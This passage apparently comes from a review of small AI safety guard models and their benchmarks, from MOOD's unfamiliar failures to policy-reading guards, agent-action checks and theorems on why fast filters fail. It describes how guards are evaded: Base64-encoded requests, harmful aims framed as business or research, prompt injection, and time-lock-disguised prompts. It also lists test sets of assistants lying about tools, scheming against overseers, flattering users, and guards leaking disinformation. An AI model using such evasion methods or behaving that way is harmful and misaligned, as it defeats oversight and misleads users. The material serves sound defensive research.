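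GLiGuard, the smallest guard in these comparisons at 0.3 billion parameters, is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, in both directions, and scores each possible label. The other guards in its comparison are decoders, which read from left to right and write out a verdict. GLiGuard receives the label names together with the text, so it can judge overall safety, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies in a single pass. In tests by its developers at Fastino Labs, reported in *GLiGuard*, its average F1 was 87.7% on prompts, where the best guard scored 89.4%, and 82.7% on answers, where the best scored 84.1%.

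These averages combine very different scores on individual tests. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, GLiGuard scored 74.3% on answers, against 92.1% for Qwen3Guard 8B. On SafeRLHF, GLiGuard scored 84.5%, while no other guard exceeded 70.5%. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard's average on answers would be 82.1% and Qwen3Guard's 88.6%. One of the prompt tests comes from the same project as GLiGuard's training data. Fastino Labs lists harmless uses of trigger words and harmful requests framed as roleplay as remaining weaknesses, which suggests that GLiGuard relies partly on surface wording.

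GLiGuard also shows how adding detectors can reduce precision. Its software can change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe" if the model detects a harm category or a jailbreak strategy. Using both overrides raised F1 from 93.4% to 98.7% on a set of plainly harmful prompts, but lowered it from 73.0% to 66.9% on OpenAI's moderation set, which has more borderline cases. Fastino Labs kept only the harm-category override.

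### Size at a fixed rate of false alarms

In the comparisons so far, each guard had its own balance between misses and false alarms. Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), instead sets each guard's threshold so that it flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, then measures recall. They trained every guard on the same data, so they could also keep certain failures out of the training set and be fairly sure that these were new to the guards.

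One of the seven sets of unfamiliar failures consists of jailbreaks. In the other six, the assistant lies about a failed tool, hides its use of a tool, writes insecure code, schemes against its overseers, flatters the user to an extreme degree or tries to control what the user does. The table gives recall for guards built on two families of models. Its last two columns are averages over the seven unfamiliar sets, calculated from the published results. Feng and colleagues' own averages, such as 29.5% for Gemma 2 2B and 40.4% for Gemma 2 27B, are higher because they include the familiar harms as an eighth set.

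| Guard built on | Familiar harms | Unfamiliar jailbreaks | Seven unfamiliar sets | Seven sets, with two added detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 46.3% | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 12.4% | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 26.5% | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 37.0% |

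Size had a modest effect on familiar harms. Going from 2 to 27 billion parameters raised Gemma's recall by 6 points, although this removed almost half of its misses. On unfamiliar jailbreaks, the gain was 22 points for Gemma and nearly 20 for Qwen. This is the clearest evidence that larger guards are better. It also fits the small gaps on ordinary benchmarks, where the prompts usually resemble those the guard was trained on.

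But a larger guard only partly makes up for gaps in the training data, and for some gaps it doesn't help at all. Even the largest guards missed at least half of the jailbreaks. None of the six caught more than about 3% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about tools or concealed their use, and none caught any of the insecure code. Larger guards also didn't always catch more. On scheming, the 1.5B Qwen guard caught 35.8% and the 32B guard caught 24.8%.

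More varied training data also helped with some failures more than others. Feng and colleagues retrained the 9B guard on six of the unfamiliar sets at a time and tested it on the seventh. They compared this with the combined catch of several guards, each trained on only one of the other sets, to show how much of the detection came from resemblance between sets. Training on all six together gave a large extra gain for hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference for most of the other failures.

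### Flagging what the guard has not seen before

It takes less compute to add a detector that checks whether a conversation resembles the training data, whatever its content. Feng and colleagues tested two main kinds. One is a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations, which measures perplexity, or how improbable each successive token is on average under the model. Extravagant flattery scores high because many of its words are unusual, but one false statement about a tool hardly changes the average over a long conversation.

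The other detector uses the guard's own activations and so needs almost no extra computation. Let *x* be the list of activations at the last token of a conversation, *μ* the average of such lists over the safe training conversations, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance,

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)],

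measures how far the new conversation lies from the usual ones, counting a deviation as larger if it is in a direction in which safe conversations seldom vary.

The system multiplies the detector's score by a weight λ, adds the result to the guard's score, and compares the total with the threshold. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harms, so they could set it without looking at any unfamiliar failures, as a real developer would have to.

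With both detectors, the system built on the 1.5B Qwen model averaged 36.7% by the researchers' own measure, against 36.0% for the 32B guard alone. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the figures were 29.9% and 28.5%. The two are effectively tied, though the larger guard has about 20 times as many parameters as the 1.5B model. Even counting the second small model that measures perplexity, the smaller system has roughly a tenth as many parameters as the 32B guard. This is probably the most useful result in the benchmark for a deployer with limited hardware. The detectors also helped larger guards, except for the 27B Gemma guard, which gained almost nothing. With the detectors, it did worse than the 9B guard, and the researchers suspect it needed different training settings.

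However, unfamiliar conversations are usually harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector it flagged 98.4%. The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to conversations like those in the training set. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's reference data lowered the false alarm rate to 7.6% and left recall on the unfamiliar failures unchanged. A developer who notices this kind of mistake can correct it with a few examples, but until then the service may block a whole group of users.

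### Prompts from outside the public benchmarks

The guards that deployers download were trained on far more data than those in MOOD, and it is hard to know which prompts are new to them. To address this, Young wrote 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful aim as business or research. Accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones for Qwen3Guard 8B, but only from 56.2% to 49.7% for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that smaller guards may generalise better.

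The two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts, which distorts the comparison. Harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labels nearly every prompt harmless will therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. This happened to Llama Guard 3 8B, whose accuracy dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%. The published totals imply that it caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so its recall may not have dropped.

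By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's recall really did fall, from about 90% on the public prompts to between 29% and 36% on the new ones. WildGuard 7B and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, the other two guards that did well on public prompts, caught about half as large a share of the new harmful prompts as of the public ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's recall was stable because it was already low on the public prompts. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and cleared only two-thirds of the harmless prompts overall.

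Young suggests that the large drops may have occurred because the guards' developers trained on the public prompts themselves, or because the guards learned the style of such prompts. Some of the errors may also come from debatable labels. In one of the new prompts, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to the company's vendor database, which could be the start of a fraud but is also something real vendors ask. Across all ten guards, the error rate on the business prompts was 96.8%. The new set has only ten harmless prompts, too few to show whether a guard that caught these requests would also block honest ones. Young also wrote the prompts to get past guards, so the drop is an estimate of what a thoughtful attacker could achieve. Ordinary traffic would presumably cause a smaller drop.

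Ciphers cause a similar failure. *TRACE* includes harmful requests encoded in simple schemes such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. When judging final answers to these prompts, YuFeng-XGuard 8B scored an F1 of 35.2% and PolyGuard 8B 29.9%, compared with 86.1% and 84.2% over the whole benchmark. Both are among the best guards in the test. Software can decode Base64 without a language model, so a deployer could decode such text before the guard reads it, at least for schemes the deployer anticipates.

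### Guards that answer the question

Some guards replied to prompts as an ordinary chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. In Young's test, this happened in 13.6% of the responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard 8B and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Some of these replies contained complete disinformation articles or scripts for manipulating people. Young's explanation is that the guards were built from general chat models, and their original behaviour returns when the safety training is too weak. Young found these replies by searching for long, conversational output and checked only a sample by hand.

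Young calls this more dangerous than an ordinary miss. That is true only if the deployer's software passes the guard's text on to someone, and normally it would just look for a label. The guard's effectiveness then depends on what the software does when it finds no label. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B labelled 49.9% of the harmful prompts unsafe and let 12.5% through, which implies that it gave no readable verdict on the remaining 38% or so. If the software blocks prompts that get no verdict, this guard stops 87.5% of harmful prompts and 34.3% of harmless ones. If the software lets them through, the guard stops only about half of the harmful ones.

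Small models have the same trouble following instructions in self-critique, but a developer can prevent it in a guard model through the model's design. GLiGuard and the guards in MOOD output only scores, so they cannot start a conversation.

A guard can also fail when familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of AI agents using tools. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 7.3%, and Qwen3Guard scored 9.8% at 0.6 billion parameters and 8.3% at 4 billion. The larger guards did no better than the smallest, so the low scores were evidently not due to a lack of size.

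To fix this, the researchers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and converted each into several formats, including a single prompt, a long conversation and a record of an agent's actions. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard to classify each version and to give versions of the same case similar internal representations. Its F1 on the agent records rose to 66.4%, close to the 66.5% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without the similarity training, it reached only 42.6%. The model also became much better at applying written policies. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and answers, its F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points.

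Pham and colleagues also trained 4B and 8B versions, which did only slightly better. This suggests that a 0.6B guard is large enough to learn the skill but had lacked training examples of it. They caution that the training cases are synthetic, and they don't claim that the guard will recognise entirely new kinds of harm.

### Languages other than English

Language is one of the largest sources of error in these benchmarks. Wang and Li report that on a multilingual set of toxic prompts, WildGuard 7B had an F1 score of 93.9% in English, 80.6% in Chinese, 41.5% in Indonesian and 17.3% in Arabic. NVIDIA's NemoGuard 8B fell from 95.4% in English to 21.1% in Arabic. A deployer who chose either guard for its English score would have almost no protection in Arabic. PolyGuard 7B, built for 17 languages, fell only from 91.2% to 84.9%.

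Model size matters more in other languages than in English. With controversial content counted as safe, Qwen3Guard's English score on this set was between 91.4% and 91.8% at all three sizes. In Arabic it was 76.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, 88.3% at 4 billion and 88.1% at 8 billion. Over all the languages, the smallest version averaged 77.8% and the other two 84.9%, so the gain stopped at 4 billion parameters, which is still small enough for a consumer graphics card. A very small model may have too little capacity to learn many languages well, or may have seen too little text in them.

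Wang and Li's guard scored 99.0% in Arabic and 90.5% in English, and its average of 97.3% was more than 12 points above any competitor's. These scores need independent confirmation, because it is surprising for a guard to do better in Arabic than in English, and because the Chinese training data that the company released draws on several of the collections used to build its benchmarks.

In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher in Chinese than in English on prompts and on final answers. However, the Chinese and English prompts were different samples, so the Chinese ones may have been more explicit. MOOD's Swahili result is also uncertain. Its 9B guard raised no false alarms in Swahili, but the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so a guard that understood no Swahili could get the same result.

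Translated benchmarks also can't test for harms specific to one country. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that guards built around English miss Chinese expressions that rely on homophones, allusion or irony. They drew up 31 categories based on Chinese regulations, trained a guard on 405,007 examples, and tested it on 51,745 others. The 8B version had an F1 of 89.8%, which they report as a relative improvement of 15.92% over Qwen3Guard 8B, implying that Qwen3Guard scored about 77%.

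The training and test examples came from the same process, which favours the new guard. The two guards also define harm differently. One of the five main groups in the Chinese list covers violations of "core socialist values", and a guard that clears some of that content may be applying its own categories correctly. A guard with fixed categories applies its developer's definition of harm, so a deployer in another country adopts that definition too.

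## Tests of guards that must apply a written policy or judge an agent's actions

A guard with fixed categories is never given the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the guard has to infer those rules from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. Such a guard is of little use to a deployer with different rules. A video game forum may need to find posts about cheating, while a review site may need to find fake reviews. A guard that serves both has to read and apply a policy it was not trained on, even where that policy contradicts its training.

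Agents, language models that act through tools such as browsers and payment services, pose a different problem because their mistakes can look harmless on their own. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user asked it to request $30 from him. A guard can catch this mistake only by comparing the payment with the request. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* notes that most guards learn from the inputs and outputs of such systems, not from their inner workings.

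### Giving the guard a policy to read

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and the content to classify under it, then writes out its reasoning and gives a conclusion. A developer can read the reasoning and reword the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI first built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching human experts' judgements.

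The scores below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The first two columns give F1 on public datasets. For the last column, the model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model got every label right.

| Model | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat | Several policies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
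| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B, before this training | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B, before this training | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |

With one policy, the 20B model did as well as a model six times its size. With several policies, it scored 2.7 points lower than the larger model, while the specialised training had raised its score by 11.5 points. Training clearly mattered more than size here, but the 20B model is too large to count as small, so the results don't show what an 8B model could do. The public sets also contain mostly familiar kinds of harm, and OpenAI applied its own internal policies on the moderation set, so these sets are a weak test of reading unfamiliar rules.

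The scores for several policies may make the models look less accurate than they are on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. A deployer with a long list of rules should still expect errors to accumulate.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be the better choice for complex risks. It recommends the policy-reading approach for new or changing harms, and for developers with too few training examples. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't match the policy. A developer who rewrites a policy to correct a misreading may therefore be relying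 on a wrong explanation.

### One policy on four models

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) compared how well four models applied the same policy. As the guard, each model had to read programmers' prompts to a coding agent and block any that contained passwords, personal data or confidential business information, or that tried to manipulate the guard. The policy was 106 lines of plain text with eight categories, criteria for each decision and 12 worked examples.

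The table gives results on 927 prompts, of which 368 were sensitive. The last column applies the earlier arithmetic. If missing a sensitive prompt and blocking a harmless one are equally bad, a guard that blocks whatever it flags does more good than harm when the share of sensitive prompts is above *f*/(*d* + *f*).

| Model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped | Break-even share |
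|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 96.5% | 3.0% | 3% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% | 19% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, two general models with 8 billion parameters that were not trained as guards, differed by more than 25 points. Llama would be below the capability floor in any workplace where fewer than about one prompt in five is sensitive, unless a leak is much worse than an interruption, which it often is. Ministral would be useful far more widely. The abstract of *PolicyGuard* gives a range of 86.4–96.5% across the four models, which leaves out Llama.

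Llama also broke the required output format in 15.5% of its replies. That probably doesn't explain its misses, because the software blocks a prompt when it can't find a decision, so a broken format should cause false alarms. The wording of the policy may have put Llama at a disadvantage, because Park and colleagues revised it after studying errors on a separate set of prompts, presumably errors made by gpt-oss-safeguard, their main classifier.

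The guard's success depended heavily on the written rules. When the researchers replaced the policy with a one-line instruction to classify the prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard stopped only 60.1% of sensitive prompts. With the policy's content written as JSON, a structured data format, it stopped 92.7%. Revising the policy took about 15 minutes and added ten lines, including a rule about Korean words that mark a document as confidential. A deployer with no machine-learning staff could do this much more easily than retrain a model. However, the researchers generated the prompts artificially, and the guard made no errors on a second hidden set of 217, so real prompts may be harder. The researchers also didn't have anyone seriously try to defeat the guard.

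### What reasoning adds

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, provide the clearest comparison between standard safety tests and unfamiliar policies. They used WildGuard's training data to train Llama 3.1 8B as a guard in several ways. They trained one version on the labels alone and another to write out its reasoning before giving a label. The reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that was given the correct labels and explained them.

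The next tests used two sets of custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSApien. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSApien describes settings where the usual safety assumptions don't hold, such as games that contain slurs or legal work that involves graphic descriptions, so a guard may have to permit content it was trained to flag. All figures are F1 scores.

| Guard | Standard tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien |
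|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.2% | 60.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 77.4% | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| Trained on labels only | 83.2% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Trained on full reasoning | 84.1% | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Trained on one-sentence reasoning | 84.1% | 87.6% | 83.7% |

WildGuard and the guard trained only on labels had the same average on the standard tests, but WildGuard scored almost 27 points lower on DynaGuardrail. It also did worse than a chat model with no guard training on both sets of custom policies. A deployer could not have predicted this from the standard scores. WildGuard probably did worse because it learned one fixed set of categories, but its different base model may also have contributed.

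Reasoning made little difference except on CoSApien, where training on labels alone did not improve the 8B model but training on reasoning added about 6 points. Shortening the reasoning to a single sentence lost most of that gain but did not lower scores on the other tests. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that brief reasoning is enough for safety classification. This seems right for familiar categories, but longer reasoning appears worthwhile when a policy contradicts what the guard has learned.

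Training on only 500 examples gave an average of 86.4% over the two custom sets, compared with 87.8% for the full training set and 84.5% for labels only. But every guard had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a model with 4 billion could learn to reason about policies equally well. Each guard also depended on a very large teacher model.

#### Training on critiques

A guard can learn from a larger model's reasoning without having to reason before each verdict. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, had larger models, including GPT-4o, write critiques explaining why labelled conversations were safe or unsafe. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to give its label first and a critique second. The training objective was the sum of two losses,

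*L* = *L*<sub>label</sub> + *L*<sub>critique</sub>,

where the first penalises wrong labels and the second penalises departures from the larger model's critique. Because the label comes first, the critique can't change the verdict on that conversation. It can only help by shaping the model's parameters during training, and a deployer who doesn't want the explanation can stop after the label.

Average F1 over four tests rose from 64.4% for the original Llama Guard 3 to 72.3% after training on labels alone and 74.8% with critiques. More than three-quarters of the improvement came from the labels. The critiques helped most on data unlike the training examples, adding 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix. They slightly lowered the score on the dataset that supplied the examples. This suggests that critiques help a guard generalise. But the tests concerned familiar kinds of harm, so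 they don't show that the critiques taught the guard to apply a new policy.

### Checking a whole sequence of actions

Some rules concern everything an agent has done so far. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that must not buy alcohol, add more than one cake or spend over $200. A guard can spot the alcohol from a single step, but to notice the second cake or the overspending, it has to keep count across steps that are each acceptable on their own.

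PolicyGuardBench pairs 2,195 rules, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without first asking for confirmation, with 733 records of agents using websites. GPT-4o drafted the rules from the records. People labelled some of the pairs, and gpt-oss-120b then produced most of the roughly 60,000 labels by imitating theirs. A guard receives one rule and a list of actions and decides whether the actions broke the rule.

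Existing safety guards were less accurate than a program that never flags anything. Rules were broken in 42.4% of pairs, so that program would have an accuracy of 57.6%, while one that always answered "violation" would have an accuracy of 42.4% and an F1 of 59.6%. The first, third and fourth versions of Llama Guard scored within 0.2 points of both figures for always answering "violation", which means that they flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 2 had an accuracy of 57.5% and an F1 of 0.2%, so it flagged almost nothing. ShieldGemma's accuracy was below 57.6% at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

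These results don't show how much the guards understood. Their developers had trained them on other categories, and the paper describes Llama Guard 3 and 4 as often labeling clear violations safe, which doesn't fit their scores. The way the researchers prompted the guards or read their answers may also have affected the results. Still, a deployer can't rely on such a guard to apply a new set of rules.

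General models did better. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the benchmark to make a guard called PolicyGuard-4B, which is unrelated to Park and colleagues' system. The table's accuracy figures are as published. The other columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 and the 42.4% share of violations, so they are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Violations caught | False alarms | Break-even share |
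|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.7% | 18% | 8% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 29% | 6% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 89% | 8% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% | 87% | 27% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 87% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 69.0% | 42% | 11% | 21% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 82% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 79% | 2% | 2% |

Without special training, the models with 3 to 8 billion parameters either missed most violations or raised far too many false alarms. If a missed violation and a false alarm are equally bad, these models do more harm than good unless agents break a rule in at least a sixth of cases. Tests on familiar categories hide this capability floor because small guards do nearly as well as large ones there. The floor differs by model family. Gemma had overcome most of the difficulty by 12 billion parameters, while the Llama results show only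 that the improvement came somewhere between 8 and 70 billion. Size didn't consistently help the Qwen3 models, as the versions with 8 and 30 billion parameters were less accurate than the 4-billion version without special training.

Training substantially reduced the model size needed for this task. It doubled the share of violations that the 4B model caught and cut its false alarms by almost two-thirds. Wen and colleagues write that the trained guard consistently outperforms strong larger models, which slightly overstates the result, because Llama 3.3 70B had higher accuracy and a higher F1 score than the guard. The benchmark also can't reliably rank the best models. When people rechecked 287 pairs, they agreed with the original labels only 89.8% of the time, so a score near 90% is about as high as the labels can support.

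Some of the trained guard's gain may also come from learning how gpt-oss-120b interprets vague rules, which the untrained models had to guess. The researchers also trained versions of the guard on four kinds of website and tested them on a fifth, where both the rules and the actions were new. Average accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on familiar sites. This is good evidence that a 4B model can learn to apply rules it hasn't seen, at least when they are similar in style to the training rules, as these were.

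The 4B guard's remaining errors were mostly missed violations, often of rules with cumulative limits. For these rules, reading a sequence differs most from reading a single message.

#### Stopping a violation in time

A guard that finds a violation after the agent has finished may be too late to prevent it, so Wen and colleagues tested guards on records cut off after one to five actions. The trained guard's accuracy was 91.0% after one action and 81.9% after five. Its average was 85.3%, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B's. The score after one action is weak evidence of skill, because Llama 3.2 3B, which caught few violations in complete records, scored 90.9% after one action and 56.9% after five. Most of the one-action records probably contained no violation, so a model that rarely flagged anything would do well on them.

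In a simulation where the guard checked actions as the agent proposed them, the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. These percentages are consistent with an increase from 5 to 8 tasks out of 49. An accurate guard can therefore help, but an agent whose actions are repeatedly blocked must still find an acceptable way to finish the task.

### Comparing an action with the user's goal

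Sometimes the only rule is that the agent should do what the user asked. An attacker can make the agent break this rule by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's open-source defence against such attacks. The defence divides the work between models of very different sizes.

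The first part, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, is a classifier with 86 million parameters that screens incoming text for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Meta also offers a 22-million-parameter version for deployers who have little hardware and need only English. The second part, *AlignmentCheck*, which its developers still call experimental, audits the agent by prompting a general language model with a few examples. It reads the entire record of the agent's reasoning and actions and looks for departures from the user's stated goal, so it can catch an injected instruction that looks harmless by itself. The third part uses fixed rules to find insecure code.

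DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that the auditor used a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, and detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset with a false positive rate of 2.5%. The small classifier detected 97.5% of attacks in a private dataset with a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier looks for text that resembles known attacks, whereas the auditor judges whether an action serves the user's purpose, so these figures don't show that the small model is the better guard. On AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, the complete system cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7%.

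Meta's division of labour suggests that its engineers thought the comparison with the user's goal needed a large model, but a design choice is weak evidence of a floor. She and colleagues tested the question more directly by running one method on 11 models. They dealt with honest mistakes, not attacks. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks each proposed action in three stages:

1. It asks whether the chosen tool is suitable for a step that advances the user's request.
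2. It asks whether each value given to the tool, such as a name or an amount, comes from the request or from earlier results.
3. It asks whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation in this context.

If any stage fails, the system can pause the agent and ask the user. The researchers compared this with asking the same model a single question, whether the action was misaligned. They used 148 misaligned records from Agent-SafetyBench, mostly involving requests that left out necessary information, and 62 from WorkBench, which has a wider mix of errors. The table shows eight of the models. In each cell, the first figure is for the single question and the second is for the three stages. The last column gives interruptions in 326 WorkBench records where the agent was completing its task correctly.

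| Model | Missed, Agent-SafetyBench | Missed, WorkBench | Successful tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 57.8% → 4.2% | 35.5% → 33.3% | 38.3% → 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.9% → 4.6% | 66.8% → 51.0% | 16.9% → 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60.8% → 1.4% | 47.7% → 29.0% | 26.7% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.6% → 2.0% | 26.5% → 15.2% | 38.3% → 18.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.0% → 1.2% | 13.9% → 2.9% | 37.3% → 14.2% |
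| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8% → 1.1% | 3.5% → 0.3% | 41.4% → 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.5% → 1.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% | 39.8% → 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 27.3% → 2.6% | 2.3% → 7.4% | 45.2% → 13.2% |

On vague requests, the method almost eliminated the differences between models. Weak models could evidently detect missing information once the software prompted them about it specifically. The false alarm rate on this benchmark is less certain because only 34 records contained no misaligned action. The 9B model's rate was 16.5%, slightly lower than with the simple question.

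On WorkBench, the 9B model still missed a third of the misaligned records, about as many as before, while Gemini 3 Flash missed almost none. Splitting the task into stages didn't enable the 9B model to notice a wrong tool or value, but the model interrupted far fewer successful tasks, which lowered its break-even share from about 37% to 18%. Only 16% of records in the WorkBench sample were misaligned, so the guard would still do slightly more harm than good if an interruption were as bad as a mistaken action. An interruption is usually less harmful, since confirming a payment takes a moment and recovering one may be impossible. Some of the interruptions may also have been justified, because a task can succeed even when the agent guessed what a vague request meant.

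ProvenanceGuard also needs the agent's plan as input. Neither benchmark recorded one, so GPT-5 reconstructed it from each proposed action. The small models' results therefore depend partly on a large model, although in real use the agent would supply its own plan. If the plan is based on a misreading of the request, an action can pass every stage and still be wrong.

She and colleagues changed only the instructions and trained none of the models, so the 9B model's result on WorkBench shows a limit of that model with those prompts, but does not establish a limit for models of its size. PolicyGuard-4B improved after training on web rules, and the 0.6B *UNIGUARD* model improved after training on agent records, so a small guard could plausibly learn this comparison too. It would need labelled examples of agents misreading their users, and the developers of both those guards had first assembled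 the examples their models lacked. A deployer can write a new policy in minutes, but a small model's ability to apply it may depend on training that someone else has already done.

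## What theory says about filters weaker than the model they protect

A guard that fails a benchmark may only need better training examples, as the smallest Qwen3Guard did for records of agents' actions. But complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task requires, can show that some failures would remain however the guard was trained. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved results of this kind about filters, which are guards that run outside a model and accept or reject its prompts or answers.

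### The prompt-filter theorem

The theorem assumes a powerful model that gives harmful answers to some prompts. A filter reads each prompt first and either blocks it or passes it on. The filter's developer may test the model during training, but the finished filter must run faster than the model. It must also let through nearly all the prompts from some harmless source, such as ordinary users, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

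A faster filter costs less to run, but Ball and colleagues give two other reasons for requiring speed. If a filter could do whatever the model can, the deployer could use it instead of the untrusted model. Someone would also have to make sure that such a powerful filter was itself safe.

The theorem states that for any model and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is an altered model and a way of disguising harmful requests with three properties:

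1. The altered model answers a disguised request almost exactly as the original would answer the same request in plain words.
2. On harmless prompts, the two models nearly always behave identically.
3. No filter that runs much faster than the altered model can tell disguised requests from harmless prompts with more than a slight advantage over guessing.

The third property makes *d*, the share of harmful items a check detects, almost equal to *f*, the share of harmless items it spoils. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, such a filter does more good than harm only when more than about half of these prompts are harmful. Under this kind of attack, the filter is below the capability floor for almost any real service.

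### Why recognising a request can take as much work as answering it

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of work. The solution requires a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. Cryptographers have long believed that there is no shortcut, but no one has proved it.

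To recognise a harmful request inside such a box, a filter has to open the box, which takes as much computation as the model has to do to open it. A much faster filter runs out of time before opening it, and it can't simply reject locked boxes, because the boxes in the proof are also built to look like ordinary prompts.

The theorem rules out only filters that are much faster than the model. If the model takes time *t* per token, these are filters whose time grows more slowly than *t*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. For a model that takes a trillion steps, an ε of 0.5 would rule out filters that take far fewer than a million steps, and an ε of 0.9 those that take far fewer than about 63 billion. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers must spend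 at least as much on safety as on capability. That goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't exclude a filter that takes half as long as the model.

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the relevant time is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Parameter count is a poor guide to this number because a language model makes a pass through its layers for each token it writes. A small guard that reasons for a thousand tokens therefore takes far more steps in sequence than a large guard that outputs a single label.

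A filter that rewrites prompts may also fail to remove a disguised request. Ball and colleagues show that such a request can survive any kind of editing that a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive. But no known watermark survives all editing, so a thorough paraphrase might still remove the request.

### Filters that read the answer

A filter that reads the model's answer has more information, but a second theorem limits these filters too. For any model, there is an altered model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter, even one more powerful than the model, can tell the altered model's harmful answers from the original's harmless ones.

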